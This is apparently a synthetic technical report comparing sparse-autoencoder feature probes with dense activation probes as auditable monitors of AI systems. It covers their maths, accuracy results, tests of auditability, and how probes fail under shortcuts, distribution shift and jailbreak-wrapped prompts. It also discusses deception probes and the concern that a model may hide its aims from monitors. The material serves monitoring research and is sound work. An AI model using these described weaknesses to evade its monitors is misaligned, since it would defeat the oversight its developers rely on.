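# Sparse named features and dense probes as auditable monitors of AI systems

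## What do the two kinds of monitor read, and what would make one auditable?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them through dozens of layers, and turns the result back into text. An activation monitor is a small classifier that computes a score from some of the intermediate numbers and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes such monitors that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

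A dense probe is a monitor that multiplies every number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It takes little compute and is often accurate, but a person learns nothing from reading its weights. A sparse probe translates the internal state into entries of a large dictionary, many of which have a short English description, and computes its score from a handful of them. Its appeal is that an outsider might read those few entries, see why an alarm went off, and object if the reason was a bad one.

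### Activations, and why a monitor would use them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds one vector of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations, and h denotes the vector for one token at one layer.

Most monitors take h from the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from that sum and adds its own output to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. That makes it a natural place to put a monitor, since later layers can get what earlier layers computed only from this stream.

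The builder still has to pick a layer, and usually picks one near the middle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after trying several on held-out data.

One reason to look inside a model is that it could hide its aims behind harmless-looking text, and a monitor that reads only the text might miss them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) give this as their motive in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They concede that the argument assumes a model which deceives on purpose forms some coherent internal representation of what it is doing. Researchers dispute whether such representations exist.

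The other reason is cost, which does not depend on that assumption. The standard alternative is to have another language model read every conversation, which Kramár and colleagues say could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed in order to answer, so the only extra expense is the probe. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at six orders of magnitude compared with language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

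### The dense probe

In its simplest form a dense probe is a logistic regression on h:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector w has one weight for each coordinate of h. The dot product w · h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and sums the results, b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts it into a number p between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold τ. To train the probe, a builder collects labeled texts, runs the model on them, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive texts and low for the negative ones.

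w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. Training can point w in any direction, which helps accuracy because the probe can use any linear trace of the target, even one the model spreads thinly over many coordinates. But w can also pick up any other difference that happens to separate the two sets of training texts.

A text has many tokens, so the builder must also decide how to pool their vectors into one score. Common choices are to average over tokens, use only the last token, take the maximum, or learn a weighting, which gives an attention probe. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested also pass h through a small neural network before scoring it. These probes are nonlinear but still dense, because every coordinate of h feeds the score. Pooling can matter as much as the choice between dense and sparse, so a comparison of the two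 kinds is fair only if both pool in ways suited to the task.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that nothing in the model's design ties a concept to a single coordinate of the residual stream. A concept is more likely to correspond to a direction that involves all the coordinates, so an auditor can't interpret w there by looking up its largest weights and asking what those coordinates stand for.

### The sparse autoencoder

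There is a further obstacle. A model with d coordinates can represent more than d concepts if it lets their directions overlap a little, an arrangement that goes by the name of superposition. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo it. It is a separate network with two steps:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h' = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder then approximates h from z. Each entry of z is a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The decoder's output, h', is therefore a sum of these directions weighted by the entries of z. The reconstruction error is e = h − h'.

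Without some further constraint this would be a pointless exercise, since a long enough z can copy h without separating anything. The constraint is that only a few features may be active at once. In the classic version the function f is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimizes

L = ‖h − h'‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term decreases as the reconstruction becomes more accurate, the second (an L1 penalty) increases with total activation, and λ sets their relative weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each z_i in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without changing h'.

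As a side effect, the L1 penalty pulls all activations toward zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a TopK function, which keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, with no penalty term. A third option, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it. Lieberum and colleagues train their JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of how large the activations are, so that the number can vary from token to token.

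The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* have from about 16,000 to about a million features. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2024, and the largest had about 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder can matter a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. This incomplete reconstruction is one of several flaws in these dictionaries that can make a sparse probe less accurate, because a monitor built on z alone has no access to the remainder, e.

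An SAE learns its features without a preset list of concepts. Afterwards, a person or, more often, another language model examines the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short label. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure, and others connected with lying, deception and power-seeking. They warn against reading too much into this last group, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. This matters for monitors because a feature labelled "deception" may be just as active when the model summarizes a novel about a con man as when it deceives a user.

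Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the entries of z "latents", to distinguish the learned direction from the concept it supposedly represents. The distinction is useful, although "feature" remains the common term.

### The sparse probe

A sparse probe applies the same logistic regression to k chosen entries of z:

p = sigmoid(v_1 z_1 + … + v_k z_k + c)

Here, k is the number of features that the classifier may consult. It is separate from the K of a TopK autoencoder, which is the number of features that may be active when the SAE rebuilds a token, so k could be 1 even if hundreds of features are active.

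To choose the k features, builders rank features individually or use a penalty to select them. Trying every combination is impractical because a dictionary of 16,384 features contains over 700 billion sets of three.

The most common method ranks features by the difference of class means, which is the gap between a feature's average activation on the positive training texts and its average on the negative ones. It keeps the k features with the largest gaps. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) select features this way on 113 classification tasks. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that features differ in scale, so one with high activations on all texts can outrank one with lower activations that separates the classes better. Dividing out the scale helps when k is below about 32 and makes little difference above that.

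Mutual information gets around the problem of scale if one asks only whether a feature is active or not. Write a for that yes-or-no fact and y for the label. The measure is then

I = Σ p(a, y) log [ p(a, y) / (p(a) p(y)) ]

summed over the four combinations. It is zero if knowing a tells one nothing about y, and it grows as a becomes a better guide. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this criterion with k set to 1, 20 and 100, and repeats the selection inside each fold of the cross-validation, so that the texts held back to choose the settings have no say in which features get in.

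Another way to select features is to train a classifier on many of them at once with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and drives most of them to zero. The features whose weights stay above or below zero are selected. Because the weights are fitted together, this method is less likely than one-by-one ranking to select two features that carry the same information. Methods can also be combined. Kantamneni and colleagues shortlist features by class means and then fit the weights under an L1 penalty.

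All of these methods use the labels of the training texts, although the SAE itself learned without labels. If the positive training texts share an accidental trait, a feature for that trait will rank high, and the sparse probe will rely on it just as a dense probe would. The claimed advantage of the sparse probe is only that someone might notice this reliance.

That advantage depends heavily on k. Kantamneni and colleagues use k = 16 for probes they describe as easily interpretable and k = 128 when they want performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim go up to k = 1,024, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, to compare the SAE probe fairly with other methods. Papers tend to call all of these interpretable because every input has, or could have, a label. But while a person can read 16 labels and their weights in a minute and understand them as a whole, nobody can do that with 1,024, many of which overlap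 and some of which cancel each other out. It would be a mistake to credit "sparse features" with both the accuracy of the large probe and the readability of the small one. This report therefore always gives k when it refers to a "sparse probe", and uses "a small named set" to mean a k of up to about 20, which is an arbitrary cut-off.

### One prompt, scored twice

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a monitor should flag requests for help breaking into computers, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, and it receives this prompt: "Our office manager left without handing over the file server password. How do I get past the login screen?"

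This example uses a model with four coordinates, whereas a real one has thousands. On this prompt, h = (1.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.8). The dense probe has learned w = (0.9, −1.4, 0.6, 1.1) and b = −1.6. Multiplying each coordinate of h by the matching coordinate of w gives 1.08, 0.70, 0.18 and 0.88, which add up to 2.84. Adding b leaves 1.24, and the sigmoid of 1.24 is 0.78, which sets off the alarm.

The sparse probe uses k = 3 features and c = −1.5:

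| Feature label | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| passwords and login details | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.40 |
| getting around a safeguard | 1.5 | 1.2 | +1.80 |
| routine office IT work | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

The contributions add up to 2.75. Adding c leaves 1.25, and the score is again 0.78.

When the dense probe raises an alarm, a reader can tell that the score cleared the threshold comfortably and that the first coordinate contributed most, but not what that coordinate represents.

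The reader can see that the sparse alarm rests on the apparent attempt to get around a safeguard and on the mention of passwords, with the signs of ordinary office work counting slightly against it. The score would have been 0.37 without the safeguard feature and 0.46 without the password feature, and either change would have prevented the alarm. So a prompt like this one has to be about passwords to be flagged. The reader could reasonably object to that and take this specific complaint to the builder, since many break-ins involve no password and people who have lost a password are often entitled to a new one.

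The sparse probe's explanation is only as accurate as its feature labels. If the feature labeled "getting around a safeguard" actually responds to screens and menus, the explanation is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. The encoder also computes each activation from all the coordinates of h, so every named feature is itself a dense direction with a cutoff. The sparse probe is therefore no simpler mathematically, and is readable only because it has few inputs and they are labeled.

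### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can err by missing a positive text or by flagging a negative one. Recall is the share of positive texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative texts it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so neither figure means much alone, and researchers usually report recall at a fixed false positive rate such as 1%.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. With 100 positives and 100 negatives there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means the positive scores higher in 9,500 of them.

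Probes may work less well in practice than their development scores suggest. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the text points to possible serious harm. Their preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught only 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could still serve as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute.

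Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. In a hypothetical service with a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with the recall and false positive rate just given would flag 43 of the harmful prompts and about 10,000 of the others. Reviewers would want to know why each prompt was flagged, and a readable monitor might help with that.

AUROC and recall at 1% false positives can also rank monitors differently. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some probes on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails and others on a few spam emails and many ordinary ones, then tested both on text messages. With one to ten positive examples, the imbalanced training raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at 1% false positives by 0.031. A claim that one monitor beats another should therefore name the measure.

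The step from emails to text messages is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts instead took more than ten times the resources. Kantamneni and colleagues tested other shifts by translating some of their test prompts into another language and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters in others. A shift can also make a monitor less reliable without lowering its AUROC. If all scores rise on new data, their ranking may stay the same while the old threshold produces many false alarms.

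### Five tests of auditability

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing in this field as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Without activations, probe weights or training data, an auditor can audit neither kind of monitor, however clear the labels are. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the properties and processes that make an audit possible. It adopts Li and Goel's requirement that third parties be able to "probe, understand, and review" how an algorithm behaves.

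That is a good goal, but it is too general for judging whether a given monitor is auditable. We can use five more specific tests instead. None of them requires names or features, so a dense probe could pass them by other means.

The first is to trace a single alarm to its causes. The auditor should be able to identify what produced a flagged text's score, then confirm it by changing that thing and watching the score fall. The table above helps by explaining the monitor's arithmetic, but it doesn't necessarily explain the model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that a useful predictor need not be something the model uses. Finding out whether the model uses it requires intervening inside the model. If the auditor changes the features from z to z* and feeds the decoder's output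 back into the model, this also deletes the reconstruction error e, and the deletion may have effects of its own. The edit h + W_dec (z* − z) is cleaner because it leaves e in place. Even a clean edit can mislead. The survey describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model did not normally use.

In a prediction test, the auditor studies an explanation of the monitor, receives new texts, and writes down which ones the monitor will flag before anyone runs it. This test is harder to fake because an explanation that merely sounds good will predict poorly. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for feature labels in a similar way. A label has weak support if it fits a few selected examples, moderate support if it predicts activation on unseen texts, and strong support if it also correctly predicts no activation on hard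 negatives, which are texts that resemble true examples but should not activate the feature. The same scale works for a whole monitor.

A third test is whether someone who did not build the dataset could discover from the monitor that it relies on a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the monitor is meant to detect. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the training set contains only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe may detect anything political, such as the name of a party, and nothing in the training set will reveal this. McKenzie and colleagues had a cruder version of the problem. The examples that GPT-4o first wrote for them relied on particular words, so they filtered out texts in which words like "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. One can run this test by planting a cue and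 seeing whether an auditor finds it.

The fourth test is whether an auditor can correct a fault by hand. Removing or reweighting part of the monitor should eliminate the fault while preserving the rest of the performance. In the invented example, setting the weight on passwords to zero would lower the office worker's prompt to 0.46 and let it through. This might not be a real repair, because real break-in attempts that mention passwords would also score lower. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the procedure on three tasks where SAE probes had performed poorly on changed inputs. They took the top eight features for each task, had one language model label them and another rank the labels by relevance to the task, and pruned the features that looked spurious. A dense probe has no list of named features to prune, so its builder would have to change the training data, or find the direction causing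 the fault and subtract it.

Finally, a repeated analysis should give the same account. SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same model can yield a different dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trains five SAEs of each type per model with different random seeds and averages the accuracy of the resulting probes. That average can stay stable while the features behind it change from run to run, in which case the reason for an alarm would depend on which dictionary the auditor loaded. Dense probes vary too. Kramár and colleagues saw large differences between probes that differed only in their random starting point, so they trained many and kept the best. But instability is a bigger problem for a monitor whose main advantage is that it gives reasons. Even a feature that recurs in every dictionary can still carry the wrong label, as Lamsiyah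 and colleagues note.

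## How accurate are a few named features on familiar data?

A readable monitor may be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate than an unreadable one, so the size of the accuracy gap matters. The gap is simplest to measure on familiar data, where the test and training texts come from the same source.

On familiar data with plenty of correctly labeled examples, a dense probe should usually do better than a sparse one, because it reads h directly and an SAE loses part of h. The argument for sparse probes is that good examples are often scarce. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 weights to set, so with 50 examples it can find many directions that separate the two classes by accident. A sparse probe only needs to find the feature for the concept, if the dictionary already has one. Researchers hoped that this built-in preference, called an inductive bias,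 would outweigh the lost information.

### A toolbox test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested that hope on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or which sport an athlete plays. Others require judgment, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 texts.

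Every probe in the main experiments used activations at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the dense baselines did best. The sparse probes used k = 16 or k = 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. Dictionary size hardly affected accuracy, but the number of features active per token did, so the experiments used the least sparse dictionary of each size.

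The dense probes used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbors (which copies the labels of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees), and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings to choose from.

The authors call their main measure the "quiver of arrows". It follows a practitioner who trains every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and then finds out how well it does on test data. The practitioner does this once with the baselines B alone and once with the SAE probes S added:

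Δ = AUROC_test(best of B and S) − AUROC_test(best of B)

"Best" always means the highest validation score. A positive Δ means that adding SAE probes to the toolbox helped. Δ can also be negative, because an SAE probe may have the highest validation score but do worse on test data than the probe it replaced.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers expected dense probes to perform better in this easy setting.

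They then made training harder. In one series they cut the number of examples in steps from 1,024 to 2, and in another they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any step of either series. Under some conditions the practitioner picked an SAE probe on as many as 40 datasets, but that number overstates their advantage because several methods reach a perfect validation score when there are only a few examples, and ties went to the SAE.

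To test label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then wrong too, so the researchers couldn't use them to choose a method. They instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe at k = 128, and logistic regression did better on average. In the same kind of comparison on eight datasets with altered test texts, the SAE probe also often did worse.

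One dataset did favor a very small set of features. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the vote. A single feature that responds to ungrammatical text did about as well overall as a probe with k = 128 and as logistic regression. On the sentences where the vote differed from the label, the single feature beat the k = 128 probe, which beat logistic regression by a wide margin.

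A classifier with one input has little room to fit mistakes in its training labels, so one would hope for this result. But the test also favors it, because a probe that has learned the original labels well must fail on the sentences where those labels are wrong. Since the overall scores were about equal, the single feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B, except on a few datasets where SAE probes did well. The authors also tested eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. At k = 16, probes using the newer designs were slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

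One weakness of the quiver is that it includes several SAE probes, which gives them more chances to get a lucky validation score, be selected, and then lower the test result. The paper acknowledges this and replies that SAE probes also lose in a direct comparison of each side's best test scores. That seems a sufficient answer, since picking the best test score is the most generous way to treat a method.

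### Why the earlier gains faded

The same team had earlier published a more favorable assessment. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the paper's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a better baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

Some of the early gains came from how they chose the best method. On very noisy datasets they had taken the highest test score among the methods, which is misleading because adding any method to a pool, even a useless one, can raise the maximum but never lower it. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer tell reliably which method would do better on the test data, and concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

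Other gains came from how activations were pooled across tokens. In 2024 a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed dense ones on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. For each text, the team took the maximum over all tokens of each feature for the SAE probes, and of each coordinate of h for the dense ones. This works well for features, because a feature for pathogens means roughly the same thing wherever it is active, but the maximum of a single coordinate of h carries very little information. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes pooled in this way did poorly.

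They therefore gave the dense side an attention probe, which learns one direction q for deciding which tokens count and another direction v for scoring them:

score = Σ_t a_t (h_t · v), where a = softmax(h_1 · q, …, h_n · q)

SAE probes beat the dense baseline on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. They won on 19.6% when SAE probes with k = 128 could take maxima over the whole text and the baseline still read only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when both could choose between pooling and the last token.

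These percentages rest on few cases. The paper refers to 60 datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The hate-speech dataset shows how a weak baseline can make an SAE probe look good. The max-pooled SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.722 for a dense probe on the last token, but the attention probe reached 0.812.

A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argues that probes on even a perfect SAE might do worse than dense probes. All tasks use the same layer, and the model may represent some concepts clearly only at another layer, or at none. A dense probe can make up for this by combining hundreds of weak clues, which a probe limited to k features can't do. Someone who replied accepts the point in principle but doubts that it would make much difference. The objection matters for judging whether SAEs describe a model correctly.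 The reason sparse probes do worse matters less to someone who needs a monitor, though the argument does suggest trying several layers before giving up on them.

### Studies that use the whole dictionary

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, come to the opposite conclusion. They tested three Gemma 2 models on tasks that include detecting jailbreak attempts, unsafe instructions and toxic comments in several languages. They report that SAE features outperform both a dense probe and a classifier based on word counts, with macro F1 scores above 0.8. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and the macro version averages the result over the classes.)

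Their preferred method sums each feature's activation over all tokens, then converts the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. Logistic regression then uses these values for every feature in the dictionary, between about 16,000 and 131,000 of them, so the results aren't evidence of how accurate a small set of named features would be.

It is also doubtful evidence about SAE features in general, because the baseline is weak. The dense probe reads only the last token, while the SAE probe gets information from every token. The same mismatch produced the 19.6% above. A fair test would need a dense probe that also pools over the text, which the study lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to zeros and ones in their own pooled experiment, and it made SAE probes worse. Their experiment isn't an exact replication, because they kept k at 128 and took maxima, whereas Gallifant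 and colleagues take sums.

Even with this handicap, the dense probe detects toxicity about as well as the SAE probe. Gallifant and colleagues report average F1 scores for two models, three layers and two versions of the test data, giving twelve comparisons. The SAE probe scores higher in seven, the dense probe in four, and they tie in one. The scores never differ by more than 0.014, and both probes average about 0.77.

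The same study reports results for the 10, 20 and 50 features whose means differ most between classes. These average about 0.75, or 0.02 below the dense probe. If this holds, ten readable inputs perform almost as well as the dense probe. But the scores for 10, 20 and 50 features are identical to two decimals in all twelve settings. Adding 40 features would probably change at least one score by 0.01, so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

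Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They ran ready-made truthful and deceptive responses through Gemma-2-27B and trained each of seven types of probe to tell the two apart, once on the activations at layer 31 and once on SAE features from the same layer. The SAE probes again used a whole dictionary, this time with 131,072 features.

Most of their tests use unfamiliar data, since the training lies come from one dataset and the test lies from another. The exception is a probe that they include as an upper bound. After each response they add the question whether it was deceptive and fill in "No" as the reply. They then train a new probe on half of the resulting activations and test it on the other half. The four test sets contain different kinds of lie:

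| Kind of lie | Dense AUROC | SAE AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about the model itself | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Picking a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two sides are nearly equal, with the dense side ahead by 0.005 on average. They are also close for the other six types of probe, but most of those types score near 0.5 on most of the test sets. That is little better than guessing, so we can learn little about either side from their similar scores.

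Moustafa and colleagues name the harmful contexts, the last two rows of the table, as the main exception, because SAE features improved some probes there. But SAE features raised AUROC by at most 0.01 on the first of these test sets, and on the second the dense version scored higher for all seven types of probe. Recall did rise for some probes. One probe's recall rose from 0.20 to 0.36 on the second set, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48. The SAE version was therefore flagging more answers overall and was no better at telling lies from honest answers.

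### Accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 features

A dictionary as a whole thus preserves most of what a dense probe can use. Testing whether a monitor with few enough features for a person to read is still accurate requires varying k and keeping everything else fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this for eight models on four public datasets. Two are for classifying film or product reviews as positive or negative, one is for classifying news stories by topic, and one is for classifying short messages by emotion. All probes in the table below average over up to the first 64 tokens. The table gives the percentage of held-out texts classified correctly, averaged over the four tasks.

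| Model | 20 random features | 1 chosen feature | 20 chosen features | 100 chosen features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47.8 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 48.0 | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.8 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 45.7 | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.7 | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
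| Gemma-2-2B | 48.3 | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 84.3 |

The random features show how much accuracy a probe can get without any relevant concept. The news task has four answers and the emotion task has six, so guessing would average about 35% over the four tasks. Twenty active features picked at random reach 47%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to the dense probe. Each feature depends on all coordinates of h, and its average over 64 tokens probably reflects something about a text's style or subject, even if the feature's label is wrong. A sparse probe that only beats guessing therefore doesn't show that its features are labeled correctly.

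Twenty well-chosen features score 31 points higher than twenty random ones and close almost nine tenths of the gap between guessing and the dense probe. The remaining gap is about 6 points, ranging from 4.9 in GPT-2 to 7.3 in Qwen-2.5-7B. With 100 features it shrinks to about 2 points, but that is no longer a small named set.

The gap between the dense probe and the 20-feature probe tends to be wider in larger models. From GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, the dense probe gains 6.4 points and the 20-feature probe gains 4.7. This could be a problem for monitoring, since the models that most need monitoring are far larger than any of these. But eight models from five families are too few to establish a trend. The dictionaries were also modest, with about 3,000 to 16,000 features and only five million tokens of Wikipedia training text. A 20-feature probe might be more accurate with a better dictionary.

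In most of these models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations, and an ordinary SAE uses features to reconstruct it. This flaw doesn't explain the gap. When the authors trained a second set of SAEs with that direction removed, the average accuracy at k = 20 changed by less than one point in every model.

Pooling had a much greater effect. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 66% when the 20 features came from the last token only, a loss about twice the gap between 20 features and the dense probe. A study could bias its result by roughly this much if it used the whole text for one method and only the end for the other.

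### What a small set costs, by type of concept

The accuracy lost by using only a few features depends on what the monitor has to detect, and averages obscure how much. For part of their collection, Kantamneni and colleagues report the AUROC scores below, all at the last token, for the best single feature, for 128 features and for logistic regression on the dense activations. The single feature comes from a different dictionary than the 128 do, so small differences between those two columns mean little.

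| What the probe has to detect | 1 feature | 128 features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clickbait headlines | 0.967 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Basketball players, from their names | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Spam text messages | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Text by ChatGPT, not a person | 0.816 | 0.953 | 0.975 |
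| Questions about someone's beliefs | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.985 |

Named features detect a fixed phrase about as accurately as a dense probe does, because the dictionary has a feature for the phrase. On the seven fixed-phrase datasets in the detailed results, 128 features score less than 0.001 below the dense probe on average. A monitor for literal mentions of a substance or a weapon might therefore need only one feature, although a keyword search might work just as well.

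For broader categories such as spam, a single feature classifies well, but much worse than the dense probe. It ranks an ordinary message above a spam message in about 9 out of 100 pairs, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the dense probe. At the low false positive rates that a monitor needs, this difference could determine whether it is usable.

Shortcuts in familiar data inflate some of the single-feature scores, so a small set of features can look more accurate than it should. The feature that scores 0.816 at identifying ChatGPT's writing is active mainly on periods and other punctuation, and in this dataset ChatGPT's texts end with a period more often than people's do. On three news-topic datasets, one feature scores about 0.99, apparently because it tracks the length of the text.

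Using only a few features loses the most accuracy where the answer depends on how several parts of a text relate to each other. In judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the dense probe scores 0.891 and 128 features score 0.823. In judging whether one sentence leaves the truth of another open, the scores are 0.856 and 0.807. The pattern isn't strict, since 128 features beat the dense probe on one test of common sense, 0.708 to 0.695. The average loss with 128 features over all 46 datasets is 0.015. A set of 16 would lose more, because accuracy rises with the number of features on almost every dataset.

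A small set of features is also less accurate on tasks with many possible answers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 20 features from GPT-2 classify the sentiment of film reviews with 81% accuracy, and 20 from Gemma-2-9B reach 91%. On the six emotions, both models reach only 59%. Twenty features leave about three for each emotion, even in a more capable model. A monitor that must distinguish several kinds of harm would face the same limit, and its builder might do better with a separate short list of features for each kind.

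## Do sparse monitors hold up better when the inputs change?

On familiar data, a probe with 20 well-chosen SAE features comes within about 6 points of a dense probe. That gap might be worth accepting for readability if the sparse probe did better on unfamiliar data, which is most of what a deployed monitor sees. Builders collect training prompts in advance, and users then send prompts with other languages, other formats and tricks that nobody anticipated.

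### Why a few features might transfer better

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide what a probe can learn from its training texts into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise holds only for those texts, and a probe stops learning it given enough training texts. Spurious correlations, or shortcuts, also hold for new texts from the same source but fail elsewhere, while true signal holds everywhere. A test on texts from the same source can't separate shortcuts from true signal, because both raise the score.

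A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up many faint shortcuts at once. An earlier study, cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), provides evidence of this. Its probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and phrasing, did no better than word counts, and failed on new data. A probe limited to a few features must use the ones that separate the classes best. If the dictionary has a feature for the concept itself, the probe should use that feature and leave out the faint cues.

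This claim is about the probe's inductive bias and does not depend on SAEs in particular. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also aims to improve generalization, by restricting deception probes to selected principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most.

The argument depends on a few dictionary features being enough to express the target, and on shortcuts being less likely than the target to have strong features of their own. The second assumption looks doubtful because an SAE learns features for whatever recurs in text, including punctuation. The single feature that best recognized ChatGPT's writing was mainly a feature for periods.

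### DeepMind's held-out jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested the hypothesis on requests with harmful intent. Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, to some of the harmful prompts. They also wrapped some harmful texts in innocent tasks, such as counting the words. A good monitor should flag a harmful request even when it includes a jailbreak, and should not flag an innocent task because it contains harmful text.

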